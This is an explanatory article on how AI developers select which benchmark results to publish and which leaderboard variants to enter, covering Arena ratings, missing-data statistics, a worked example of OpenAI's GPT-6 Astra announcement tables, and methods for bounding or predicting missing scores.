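# Selective participation and non-reporting by developers in AI leaderboards and evaluations

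## How AI models are compared and who supplies the scores

People who buy, study or regulate AI models compare them mainly by test scores. Companies announce new language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write and carry out tasks) with tables comparing their scores with those of rival models. Developers, the companies or groups that build the models and control access to them before release, decide much of what goes into these tables. They choose which tests to report, which versions of a model to enter, and which outsiders may test a model early. Selective participation and non-reporting occur when these decisions keep results out of view, so that comparisons depend on the developers' choices as well as on the models.

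The basic tool for comparing AI models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. SWE-bench Verified consists of software engineering problems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. Once all the leading models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes them, so a developer can have a good reason to stop reporting it.

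Developers publish their results mainly in release announcements and model cards. A release announcement is a blog post or press release for customers and journalists. A model card describes a model's uses, test results and limits, and longer versions are called system cards. Announcements carry the most weight in public comparisons. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) argues that they have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers establish what counts as the state of the art. The paper also considers it unlikely that an announcement reflects everything a company tests internally, and describes its benchmarks as "a curated subset presented to external audiences".

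A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks or by users' votes. The best-known leaderboard based on votes is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Its founders built it because fixed questions can leak into training data and because many everyday requests have no single right answer to score against (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

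### Who measures, and who can leave a gap

Many scores are self-reported. The developer runs the benchmark, chooses the settings, and alone decides whether to publish the result. If no score is published, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the developer ran the test and disliked the result or never ran it. Announcements typically include a few rivals' scores too, so one developer's choices also affect what the public sees of another's model.

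Other scores come from organisers who use the same access as everyone else. Once a model is on public sale, or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download, an organiser can test it without asking the developer. Some scores may still be missing, often because the organiser lacks money. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), a study by two Microsoft researchers, reports that a full round of evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. The developer can cause a score to be missing only indirectly, for example by keeping the model off the market or shutting down an old version.

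An organiser who wants to test a model before its release needs the developer's consent, so either the organiser or the developer can be the reason a score is missing. Arena's rules as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, set different procedures for public and unreleased models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it cannot pause or stop, and it publishes the score at the end. It lists an unreleased model under an anonymous label and collects votes until the rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. If the rating settles, Arena reports it privately to the developer and takes the model down.

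### Four choices

Developers can shape a comparison at four points, the first of which is choosing which benchmarks to report. Baack and colleagues found that nearly two thirds of the benchmarks in 11 developers' 2025 announcements appeared in only one developer's announcements.

Developers also choose which variants of a model to submit. Variants are different versions that could be released under the same name. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

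Developers also affect the ranking by choosing which models to release. Arena lists only models that the public can use or that their developers have publicly committed to release within two weeks of the score. If a developer tests a model there anonymously and then shelves it, the model does not appear in the public ranking, whatever its score.

Finally, developers choose which outside evaluators can test a model before release. Arena's anonymous previews are one example of such access, and in 2026 a dispute arose in Britain over evaluators' access to models.

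The four choices differ in how far an outsider can undo them. If a developer leaves a benchmark out of an announcement, anyone with a budget can run it on the released model. Outsiders cannot test a discarded variant or an unreleased model.

### The score matrix and its empty cells

All the scores can be arranged in one table, called the score matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of it is blank. Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled one in May 2026. They started from the announcements, model cards and technical reports of a few prominent models, followed every mention of another model to that model's own documents, and then searched a list of leaderboards for missing scores. Their matrix covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, and 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) held a score. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and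 benchmarks with fewer than 8, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with 23.3% of the cells filled.

Roughly half of their scores came from a source other than the model's developer. But where sources disagreed, they chose the figure from the release announcement first and used leaderboards last. That rule is sensible for getting consistent settings, but it favors developers' own numbers.

The harm done by missing scores depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, which differ in how the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself and on everything on record about the model and the benchmark, including dates, developer and other scores.

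Scores are missing completely at random if every cell has the same chance of being blank, regardless of the score or the record. The filled cells are then a fair sample of the whole. Gaps caused by technical accidents come close to this. For *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), researchers collected models' answers to 61,498 test questions but were missing 47,521 of about 1.1 million entries (4.29%), chiefly because some model versions had become unavailable. These gaps are only roughly random, since old versions probably disappear sooner than new ones.

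Scores are "missing at random" if the chance that a score is missing depends only on recorded information. The name is confusing because the gaps can follow a very regular pattern. For example, a benchmark released in 2026 will have no scores for models that their developers retired in 2025, and the two dates explain the gap regardless of how those models would have scored. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe a pattern that may be partly of this kind, in which popular models have scores on popular benchmarks but obscure models have almost none on obscure benchmarks. An analyst who knows the dates and the popularity of the models and benchmarks can correct for them.

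Scores are missing not at random if the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after accounting for the model's other known results. Suppose two models have similar results elsewhere, which predict a score of about 55 on a new coding benchmark. One scores 61 and its developer publishes the result, while the other scores 47 and its developer does not. The earlier results don't distinguish the two models, so no correction based on them can recover the missing score. Private variants on Arena can produce the same kind of gap, because the developer may see the ratings before deciding which variant to release.

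A blank cell looks the same in all three cases, and a real matrix will contain a mixture of them. Even knowing why a score is missing may not be enough to tell which case applies. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which simulates all three patterns for individual test questions, lists slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as sources of completely random gaps. But it also gives test items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random. The right label for a refusal depends on whether the model tends to refuse questions it would have got wrong.

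### The Arena score

Arena has no fixed questions and bases its scores on visitors' votes. A visitor types a request and sees answers from two models, picked by the site, side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, a tie, or a rejection of both as bad. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted.

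Counting each model's wins would be unfair to those that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each competitor a positive strength. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, state it in its simplest form, where a and b are the strengths of models A and B:

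P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A model with three times the strength of its opponent should win three votes in four. A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter, since doubling every strength changes no prediction. Two models that have never been paired can still get comparable ratings through shared opponents.

Strengths are awkward to read, so Arena reports them on a scale borrowed from chess, where a rating R stands for a strength of 10^(R/400). Putting that into the formula gives the version that *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also derives from Bradley-Terry:

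P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, because 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64. A 50-point lead corresponds to 57%, and a 400-point lead to 91%, or odds of ten to one. These percentages are not strictly win rates, because Arena's organisers count a tie as half a win and half a loss.

Some published percentages are lower. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) gives ten-to-one odds for 400 points but only 53% for 50 points. The second figure follows from using natural logarithms instead of base ten, which would also turn the 64% into 56%. Base ten is the better reading because the site previously used Elo, the chess system that uses the base-ten formula. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, reported in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that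 it had switched to Bradley-Terry and that the two methods gave very similar average ratings.

Elo ratings change after every game because the system assumes that players improve or decline. LMSYS switched to Bradley-Terry because it weights all votes equally and assumes that each competitor stays the same, which suits a language model as long as each name refers to one version. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version rated 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS could not tell whether users preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and opponents had changed in the meantime.

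A gap of that size is large by recent standards. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored 1503, 1495, 1494 and 1481, according to Stanford HAI. At those scores, the top model should beat the fourth in only about 53% of votes. Because the leaders are so close, a developer that gains even 20 points by picking its best-scoring variant can move up several places.

### What selective reporting is not

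Selective reporting means publishing some results and omitting others depending on how good they are. It often comes up with three other complaints, which have different remedies.

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions during training can recall answers that it could not have worked out, so its score overstates its ability. Publishing every result would not fix this, because every score could be inflated in the same way.

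Tuning to a benchmark is a milder practice, in which a developer adapts a model to the kind of task a test contains, without necessarily using the test's own questions. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena conversations, and compared them on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar requests. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, but there was little benefit on other tasks.

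False reporting means publishing a score that no test produced, or misdescribing what the developer tested. A mismatch between a developer's score and an independent one is weak evidence of false reporting, because scores also vary for other reasons. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that the same model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between identical runs, and that changing the software that administers the test can move a score by more than 5 points.

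The complaints can be hard to separate in practice. Critics of Llama 4 accused Meta of entering specialised variants to climb leaderboards and of possibly training on test questions. Meta disputed the claims. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The votes for that version were real, but readers could mistake them for votes on the model that Meta had released for download.

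Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published score is accurate. For example, model A might score 80, 74 and 50 on three benchmarks, and model B 76, 70 and 67. B has the higher average, 71 against 68. But if B's developer publishes all three scores and A's developer leaves out the 50, even a careful reader who compares the models only on the benchmarks they share would find A ahead on both.

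## Which benchmarks developers choose to enter and announce

Developers can most easily leave out a weak score when readers don't expect a standard set of benchmarks, and in 2025 there was no such set. Baack and colleagues found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases from that year.

### What developers announced in 2025

The releases came from 11 developers, whom Baack and colleagues picked for their standing on Chatbot Arena and their place among the notable models in Stanford's 2025 index. Seven are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). For each release, the researchers read the main announcement and manually recorded every benchmark in it. They counted versions of a test that differed only in scoring as one benchmark, and different sizes of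 a model as one release. In 27 of the 139 releases, the developer highlighted no benchmarks.

The study deliberately excludes model cards and research papers because it examines how companies advertise their models to the general public. This limits its data as evidence of concealment. If a developer reports a poor result deep in a system card but leaves it out of the blog post, the study counts the benchmark as absent, although a patient reader could find the score.

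Developers' announcements had few benchmarks in common. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, including 89 (38.5%) that appeared in a single release. Another 13.0% appeared in announcements from two developers and 10.0% in announcements from three, so fewer than one in seven appeared in announcements from four or more.

A few benchmarks were common ground. To rank them, the researchers used the geometric mean of two counts:

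popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

This scoring method stops one developer with many releases from deciding the ranking. A benchmark that a single developer highlighted in 36 releases would score 6, while one that nine developers highlighted in 16 releases between them would score 12. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics contest, ranked first, followed by GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most common benchmark in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

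Different groups of developers also favoured different benchmarks. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench ranked first for models with downloadable weights and fourteenth for closed models.

Developers who report the same benchmark may present it as evidence of different abilities. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" in one release to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another. A reader who compares developers' scores under a heading such as reasoning is therefore comparing different tests.

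Developers increasingly write the benchmarks themselves. People working in industry made up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, and academics 39.0%. Among benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%, and for the new benchmarks that Western developers used, the industry share reached 64.5%. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Rivals have little reason to advertise a competitor's benchmark, which explains some of the lack of overlap in the benchmarks developers use. It can't explain most of it, since 36 is only a quarter of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used.

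Low overlap makes models hard to compare, but it is weak evidence that developers were hiding anything. The 139 releases include models that generate images, audio or video, for which nobody would expect a GPQA score. Also, 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, too late for some of that year's models. Baack and colleagues did not try to learn whether the omitted results were worse than the published ones, which would require finding or producing the missing scores.

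### Published scores against independent runs

False numbers are easier to check than missing ones because there is a published figure to test. The research group Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with the results of its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, among models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
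|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error of its own score, which measures how far chance could have moved that score. For GPT-5, the ratio is 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55. By convention, chance is considered an unlikely explanation only if the ratio is above 1.96 or below -1.96. The largest ratio was 1, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. A developer could inflate a score by having the model answer many times and taking the majority answer, but Epoch AI found no sign of that.

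The comparison makes large fabrications unlikely but can't rule out small ones. With standard errors between 2.0 and 3.2 points, a developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points for the test to detect it. The test is probably too lenient, because most of that error reflects the small number of questions in GPQA Diamond, and both sides used the same questions. Six of the seven figures that actually came from developers were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference for the seven was 1.1 points. Slightly better settings or a lucky run would be enough to produce that difference.

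The eighth figure, Mistral's, shows how hard it is to interpret a missing score. Mistral had not reported a GPQA result for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. That score is by far the lowest in the table, but Mistral Large dates from July 2024 and the other seven models from 2025, a year in which scores rose quickly. Judging fairly whether Mistral had a motive to leave the score out would require comparing it with rivals' scores from the summer of 2024.

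Epoch AI's eight comparisons cover only GPQA Diamond, a well-known benchmark that anyone can run on a public model. A developer that published a false score on it would run a high risk of getting caught. The risk is lower on obscure or private benchmarks. Still, if published scores are usually accurate to within about three points, the choice of which scores to publish can easily matter more than errors in the scores.

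### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. The results tables in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, have 40 rows, with columns for Astra, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and four rivals: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The list below gives every row, the number of rows with at least one rival's score, and the number in which a rival beat Astra.

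| Field | Benchmarks | Rows with a rival's score | Rows a rival led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0, ScreenSpot-Pro | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Professional work | AutomationBench, BenchCAD, BrowseComp, OpenScore String Quartets, internal design tasks, internal data science tasks, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode Extended, FrontierCode Main, internal database migration tasks, Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 6 of 6 | 3 |
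| Academic | Terminal-Bench Science, FrontierMath Tier 4, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Science and health | GeneBench Pro, MedChemBench, LifeSciBench, HealthBench Professional | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, ExploitBench (June to August 2026), SRE-Bench, SEC-Bench Pro | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Alignment | Computer use safety (two rows), circumvention, ExploitGym honeypot, Impossible ExploitGym, hallucination | 1 of 6 | 0 |
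| Long context | MRCR (two rows) | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-3, ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-1 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

OpenAI's announcement of Astra included some benchmarks on which the model lost. In the 27 rows that allow a comparison, Astra led in 21, tied for first in one and trailed in five. The largest loss was on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, where Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra also trailed Fable 5.1 by 61.2 to 65.7 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI included that result even though the announcement opens by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Omitting it would have gained OpenAI little, because Artificial Analysis publishes the index itself.

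In these rows, Astra was 12.0 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench Science and 7.8 points behind it on Humanity's Last Exam. The largest difference in Epoch AI's table was 2.8 points. A developer can change how its model compares with a rival far more by choosing which of two honest results to report than by misstating one of them by an amount small enough to go unnoticed.

Astra has a score in all 40 rows, while the four rivals have scores in 71 of their 160 cells, or 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash has scores in eight rows. A developer's own column is full almost by definition, because the developer chose the rows after deciding what to publish. Readers can see where a rival's score is missing, but they could not see a gap if OpenAI had run a benchmark on Astra and left it out.

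Outsiders also cannot check some of the rows. At least nine are tests that OpenAI built for its own use, including the design, data science and database tasks and most of the alignment tests. OpenAI said it built ExploitBench (June to August 2026) to test Astra on recently discovered software flaws, because exposure to older ones might have affected results on the existing benchmark. The precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders have to take the 39.0% result on trust.

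### What disappeared between releases

A developer's previous announcement is the closest thing readers have to a list of the results to expect. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 Sol in two steps and was open about selecting results for the first. In the preview, it shared evaluations "highlighting improved agentic capabilities" (the ability to carry out long tasks without help), and it promised a wider set of results for the general release.

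OpenAI's wider set of results for GPT-5.6 included at least one benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, Sol scored 64.6% and Fable 5 scored 80%, a gap that Willison pointed out in his post on the release. The results also included GDPval-AA, in which models do realistic office work and receive a chess-style rating. Sol was rated 1,748 and Fable 5 was rated 1,760.

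In its tables for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped at least two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and GDPval-AA. Its earlier model had trailed Fable 5 on both. OpenAI kept Agents' Last Exam, BrowseComp and DeepSWE, and moved to newer versions of Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and the two Artificial Analysis indices.

That looks suspicious, but some evidence points the other way. The twelve-point gap on GDPval-AA was hardly embarrassing, since it equals a win rate of about 52%. OpenAI also kept the Intelligence Index, on which Sol had trailed Fable 5 as well. And one of the benchmark updates made OpenAI's models look worse against Fable 5. OpenAI's figures for version 1.1 of the Coding Agent Index had put Sol ahead of Fable 5 by 80 to 77.2, but in the Astra tables, which use version 1.4, Fable 5 leads Sol by 67.2 to 65.1 and narrowly leads Astra.

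The omission of SWE-Bench Pro is harder to excuse. Astra would have needed to beat Sol by 15.4 points to match Fable 5. In the six coding results that OpenAI did publish, Astra beat Sol by 21.2, 20.6, 5.8, 3.9, 1.9 and 1.4 points. Only two of those gains would have been enough, so Astra more likely than not still trailed Fable 5. This is a guess based on similar benchmarks, and one independent run of SWE-Bench Pro on Astra would settle it.

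OpenAI's next release, in November 2026, allows a different comparison, between the results the press reported and those of an outside tester with a fixed set of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding tasks with less text generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and 9 points on Terminal-Bench Science, along with new highs and lower prices. It also reports that the smaller model, Sol, scored within half a point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

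The tester's own results agree with much of this (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The new Astra gained 5 points on the Intelligence Index, placing second to Claude Fable 5.2, and led on Terminal-Bench Science. But on the Coding Agent Index, which OpenAI had included in its tables two months earlier, the new Astra did no better than the old one. The new Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor, mainly because it lost 14 points on a test of answering questions about software, where it left out key facts more often.

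Because Artificial Analysis runs the same index on each new model, the flat coding result came out on release day along with the good ones. A news summary does not show what OpenAI's full tables left out, so this example does not establish a second case of a dropped benchmark.

### Benchmarks that companies enter by choice

Developers can choose whether to take part in some benchmarks. The best known of these is MLPerf, a family of speed tests for AI chips and computer systems, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Hardware companies decide which tests to enter in each round, and most enter only some. MLCommons publishes the results by company, system and test, so anyone can see which tests a company skipped.

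Outsiders cannot see why a company skipped a test. It may have run the test in private, disliked the result and stayed out, or it may sell a chip for which the test makes no sense. But the organiser sets the list of tests before companies decide which to enter, so someone comparing two chips knows every test each company could have entered and can discount a record that consists of one well-chosen win. Readers of model announcements have no such list, because there are 231 benchmarks in circulation and no agreed core.

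### Innocent reasons for an omission

Developers have several good reasons to drop a benchmark. The most common is probably saturation, when the leading models all score close to the maximum. OpenAI reports that Astra saturated ExploitBench (100%), ARC-AGI-3 (99.9%) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (98%), so it would not be surprising if OpenAI left them out of its next results tables.

The last published scores don't support saturation as a reason for dropping SWE-Bench Pro, where the best model in OpenAI's comparison scored 80%, or GDPval-AA, where ratings have no maximum. OpenAI also still reports GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1, although both are almost fully saturated, with Astra scoring 96.0% and 98.5% respectively, so saturation evidently doesn't always lead it to drop a benchmark.

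Some benchmarks contain wrong answers, and a developer may fairly refuse to be judged by them, but in practice such errors seem to deter developers very little. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam in announcements came after the criticism. A developer that cites errors as its reason for dropping a benchmark is more convincing if it also dropped equally faulty benchmarks on which its models do well, if it lists the faulty questions so that others can check them, and if it raised the problem before its own models had been scored.

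Cost is an obstacle for small developers and academic groups, but it is a poor explanation for missing results from a company of OpenAI's size, especially on a benchmark that the company ran on its previous model a few months earlier. Cost better explains why rivals' results are missing from a developer's comparison tables, since the developer has to pay its competitors' prices to test their models. Refusals can also make testing a rival's model difficult. When OpenAI ran HealthBench Professional on Fable 5.1, it had to use answers from Opus 5 where Fable 5.1 refused.

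Finally, a model may be made for a particular job. A speech generator doesn't need a chemistry score, and a developer that sells a coding assistant can reasonably report only coding tests. The broader the developer's claims about the model, the less this justifies leaving out other results. Coding tests can support the claim "our best model for programmers", but calling a model the most intelligent in the world invites comparison on every kind of benchmark.

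These reasons can all be true and still hide selective reporting, because a developer can have a good reason to drop ten benchmarks and act on it only for the three where it lost. A single omission therefore proves little. The most direct evidence would be a dated internal record of which benchmarks the company planned to publish, made before it saw the scores. If the announcement matches the plan, the scores can't have influenced the choice. The company would need to explain any planned benchmark that it ran but didn't report.

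Outsiders could partly test for selective reporting without such records. For each release, they could list the benchmarks that the developer reported for its previous model and those that several rivals reported in the preceding months. They would then exclude saturated and discredited benchmarks using a rule fixed in advance, collect independent scores on the rest, and compare the model's standing against its rivals on the reported benchmarks with its standing on the omitted ones. Omissions made for reasons unrelated to performance should include good and bad results alike. If models consistently did worse against rivals on the omitted benchmarks, by more than the benchmarks' age and difficulty could explain, that would be evidence of selective reporting, even if each omission had a plausible excuse.

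The study would need to cover many releases, because one model's results vary so much between benchmarks. It would also miss every benchmark that outsiders cannot run, including at least nine internal tests in the GPT-6 Astra tables and any others that OpenAI ran but never mentioned.

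## How missing scores distort averages and rankings

Suppose that two models, A and B, take the same five benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented.

| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 75 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 64 |
| Model B | 78 | 74 | 69 | 65 | 64 | 70 |

Model B outscores model A by an average of 6 points across five benchmarks. A leads by a point or two on each of the first three, but B leads by 15 and 19 points on the last two. B's developer publishes all five scores, while A's developer publishes only the first three. Anyone comparing the models has to decide how to handle A's two missing scores.

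### Common treatments of the blanks

| Treatment of A's blanks | A's average | B's average | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average whatever each developer published | 75 | 70 | A |
| Use only the benchmarks they share | 75 | 73.7 | A |
| Fill A's blanks with B's scores | 70.8 | 70 | A |
| Let the missing scores be anything from 0 to 100 | 45 to 85 | 70 | Undecided |

The first treatment, the crudest, compares A's average on three benchmarks with B's average on five, including the two on which B scored lowest. It penalizes B's developer for reporting those two scores, since omitting them would raise B's average to 73.7.

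Filling A's blanks with B's scores assumes that the two models are equally good on the benchmarks A's developer didn't report. This shrinks A's lead but can't remove it, because A is ahead on every benchmark its developer did report. Counting the blanks as zeros would put A at 45 and get the order right, but only by making the absurd assumption that A would score zero on every missing benchmark. It would also push any model with scores missing for an innocent reason towards the bottom of the table.

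Methods for handling missing scores often assume that the scores are missing for innocent reasons. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023), an early study of ranking language systems with missing results, attributes the gaps to factors such as the cost of running a model. A method that works well on such gaps can still fail when developers choose which scores to leave out.

### Why using shared benchmarks doesn't remove the bias

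Restricting the comparison to shared benchmarks looks fair because both models face the same questions. It does solve one problem, since neither model can gain by taking easier tests. But the true difference between the models has two parts:

true difference = (share published × average difference there) + (share omitted × average difference there)

For A minus B, this is 0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × (−17) = −6. The shared-benchmark comparison includes the 1.33 but not the −17. Its result is accurate for the three shared benchmarks, but A's developer chose those three.

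The comparison would be sound only if the omissions had nothing to do with how A did relative to B. If A's developer had left out the two newest benchmarks because they appeared after A's release, for example, A's results on them should resemble its results elsewhere, apart from chance and any real change in what benchmarks test. The comparison can also remain sound if a developer omits a benchmark because every model scores badly on it, since a hard test lowers both models' scores.

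Adding more benchmarks doesn't help if a developer keeps choosing which scores to publish in the same way. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and a coin toss decides which one wins each benchmark by 5 points. If A's developer publishes only its wins, 100 benchmarks will leave about 50 with scores for both models, and A will lead by 5 points on all of them. With 1,000 benchmarks, there will be about 500, and A will still appear to lead by 5 points.

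The same method is much safer when the organiser runs every test. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, was missing 232 outputs (1.15%). The gaps were uneven, with one model lacking 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs. When the researchers rescored the models using only the scenarios that all 18 had completed, seven models in the middle of the ranking changed position, while both ends stayed the same. Even 1% of missing data can therefore reorder models that are close together, but here each model stayed within the uncertainty range already published for its rank.

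Kearns (2026) had a similar problem in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, where 181 of the 4,576 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard had incomplete results. Kearns dropped those models after finding that the gaps were unrelated to model size, publication date or overall performance. This is reasonable for a leaderboard whose organiser runs the tests. The check would be less reassuring for scores that developers announce themselves, because it can't rule out that scores are missing not at random.

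### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski has long argued for starting with what the data show when nobody assumes anything about the missing part. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, splits an average into an observed part and a missing part, then gives the missing part its lowest and highest possible values. For model A:

- lowest average: 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 0 = 45
- highest average: 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 100 = 85

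The interval's width is the share of missing scores times the range of possible scores, here 0.4 × 100 = 40 points. The interval must contain A's true average of 64. It also contains B's 70, so it doesn't determine which model ranks higher.

Manski's example is the US family poverty rate. In 2011, 38.4% of the families in a large government survey had missing income data. The poverty rate could have been anywhere from 13.9% to 33.9%, but the Census Bureau reported a single estimate of 17.6% after filling each gap with an answer from a similar family. That estimate depends on the assumption that people who don't answer resemble those who do. Manski points out that no one can test this assumption with the survey data, because the test would require the missing incomes.

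Bounds become very wide when most of a table is empty. The filtered score matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled in May 2026 had scores in 23.3% of its cells, so the bounds on a typical model's average across all its benchmarks would be about 77 points wide. (This ignores the few benchmarks that don't use a percentage scale.)

A reader can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions. If A's missing scores must lie between 40 and 80, its average lies between 61 and 77, so either model could still rank first. A beats B only if its two missing scores average more than 62.5. B averaged 64.5 on the same two benchmarks, so a reader who thinks A would do more than 2 points worse than B there should rank B first.

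### Predicting missing scores from published ones

An analyst can estimate the likely values of missing scores instead of considering every possible value. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the known scores in a matrix of models and benchmarks can help predict the missing ones. This is called matrix completion. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) defines the task as predicting a model's score on a benchmark without any of its answers to that benchmark. The prediction has to come from the model's results on other benchmarks and other models' results on the same benchmark.

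Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a completion method called BenchPress. They fitted it to their filtered matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, since the raw one was only 7.6% full. The method works in five steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where models bunch together. Going from 98% to 99% then counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%.
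2. Rescale each benchmark so that its published scores have an average of 0 and a standard spread of 1.
3. Make a first prediction for each cell by adding an adjustment for the model's general strength and one for the benchmark's published average.
4. Correct that prediction with two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.
5. Reverse the first two steps to get back to ordinary scores.

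The full prediction for model m on benchmark b, before the last step, is:

prediction = overall average + model adjustment + benchmark adjustment + (u₁ × v₁) + (u₂ × v₂)

Each model has its own u's, and each benchmark has its own v's. The correction has "rank 2" because it uses two pairs of u and v. One pair might, for example, describe how strong a model is at coding and how much coding skill raises scores on a benchmark, though nobody assigns these meanings in advance. A computer starts with random values, finds the best u's while holding the v's fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. A small penalty on large values keeps a few scores from influencing the result too much.

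Using more than two pairs made predictions worse, even with 133 benchmarks. As a second check, the researchers took blocks of the matrix with no gaps and found that two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models. The first factor corresponds to general ability. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and web search and competition mathematics towards the other. This check is weaker evidence than it sounds because some of the blocks were tiny, including one with 13 benchmarks but only six models.

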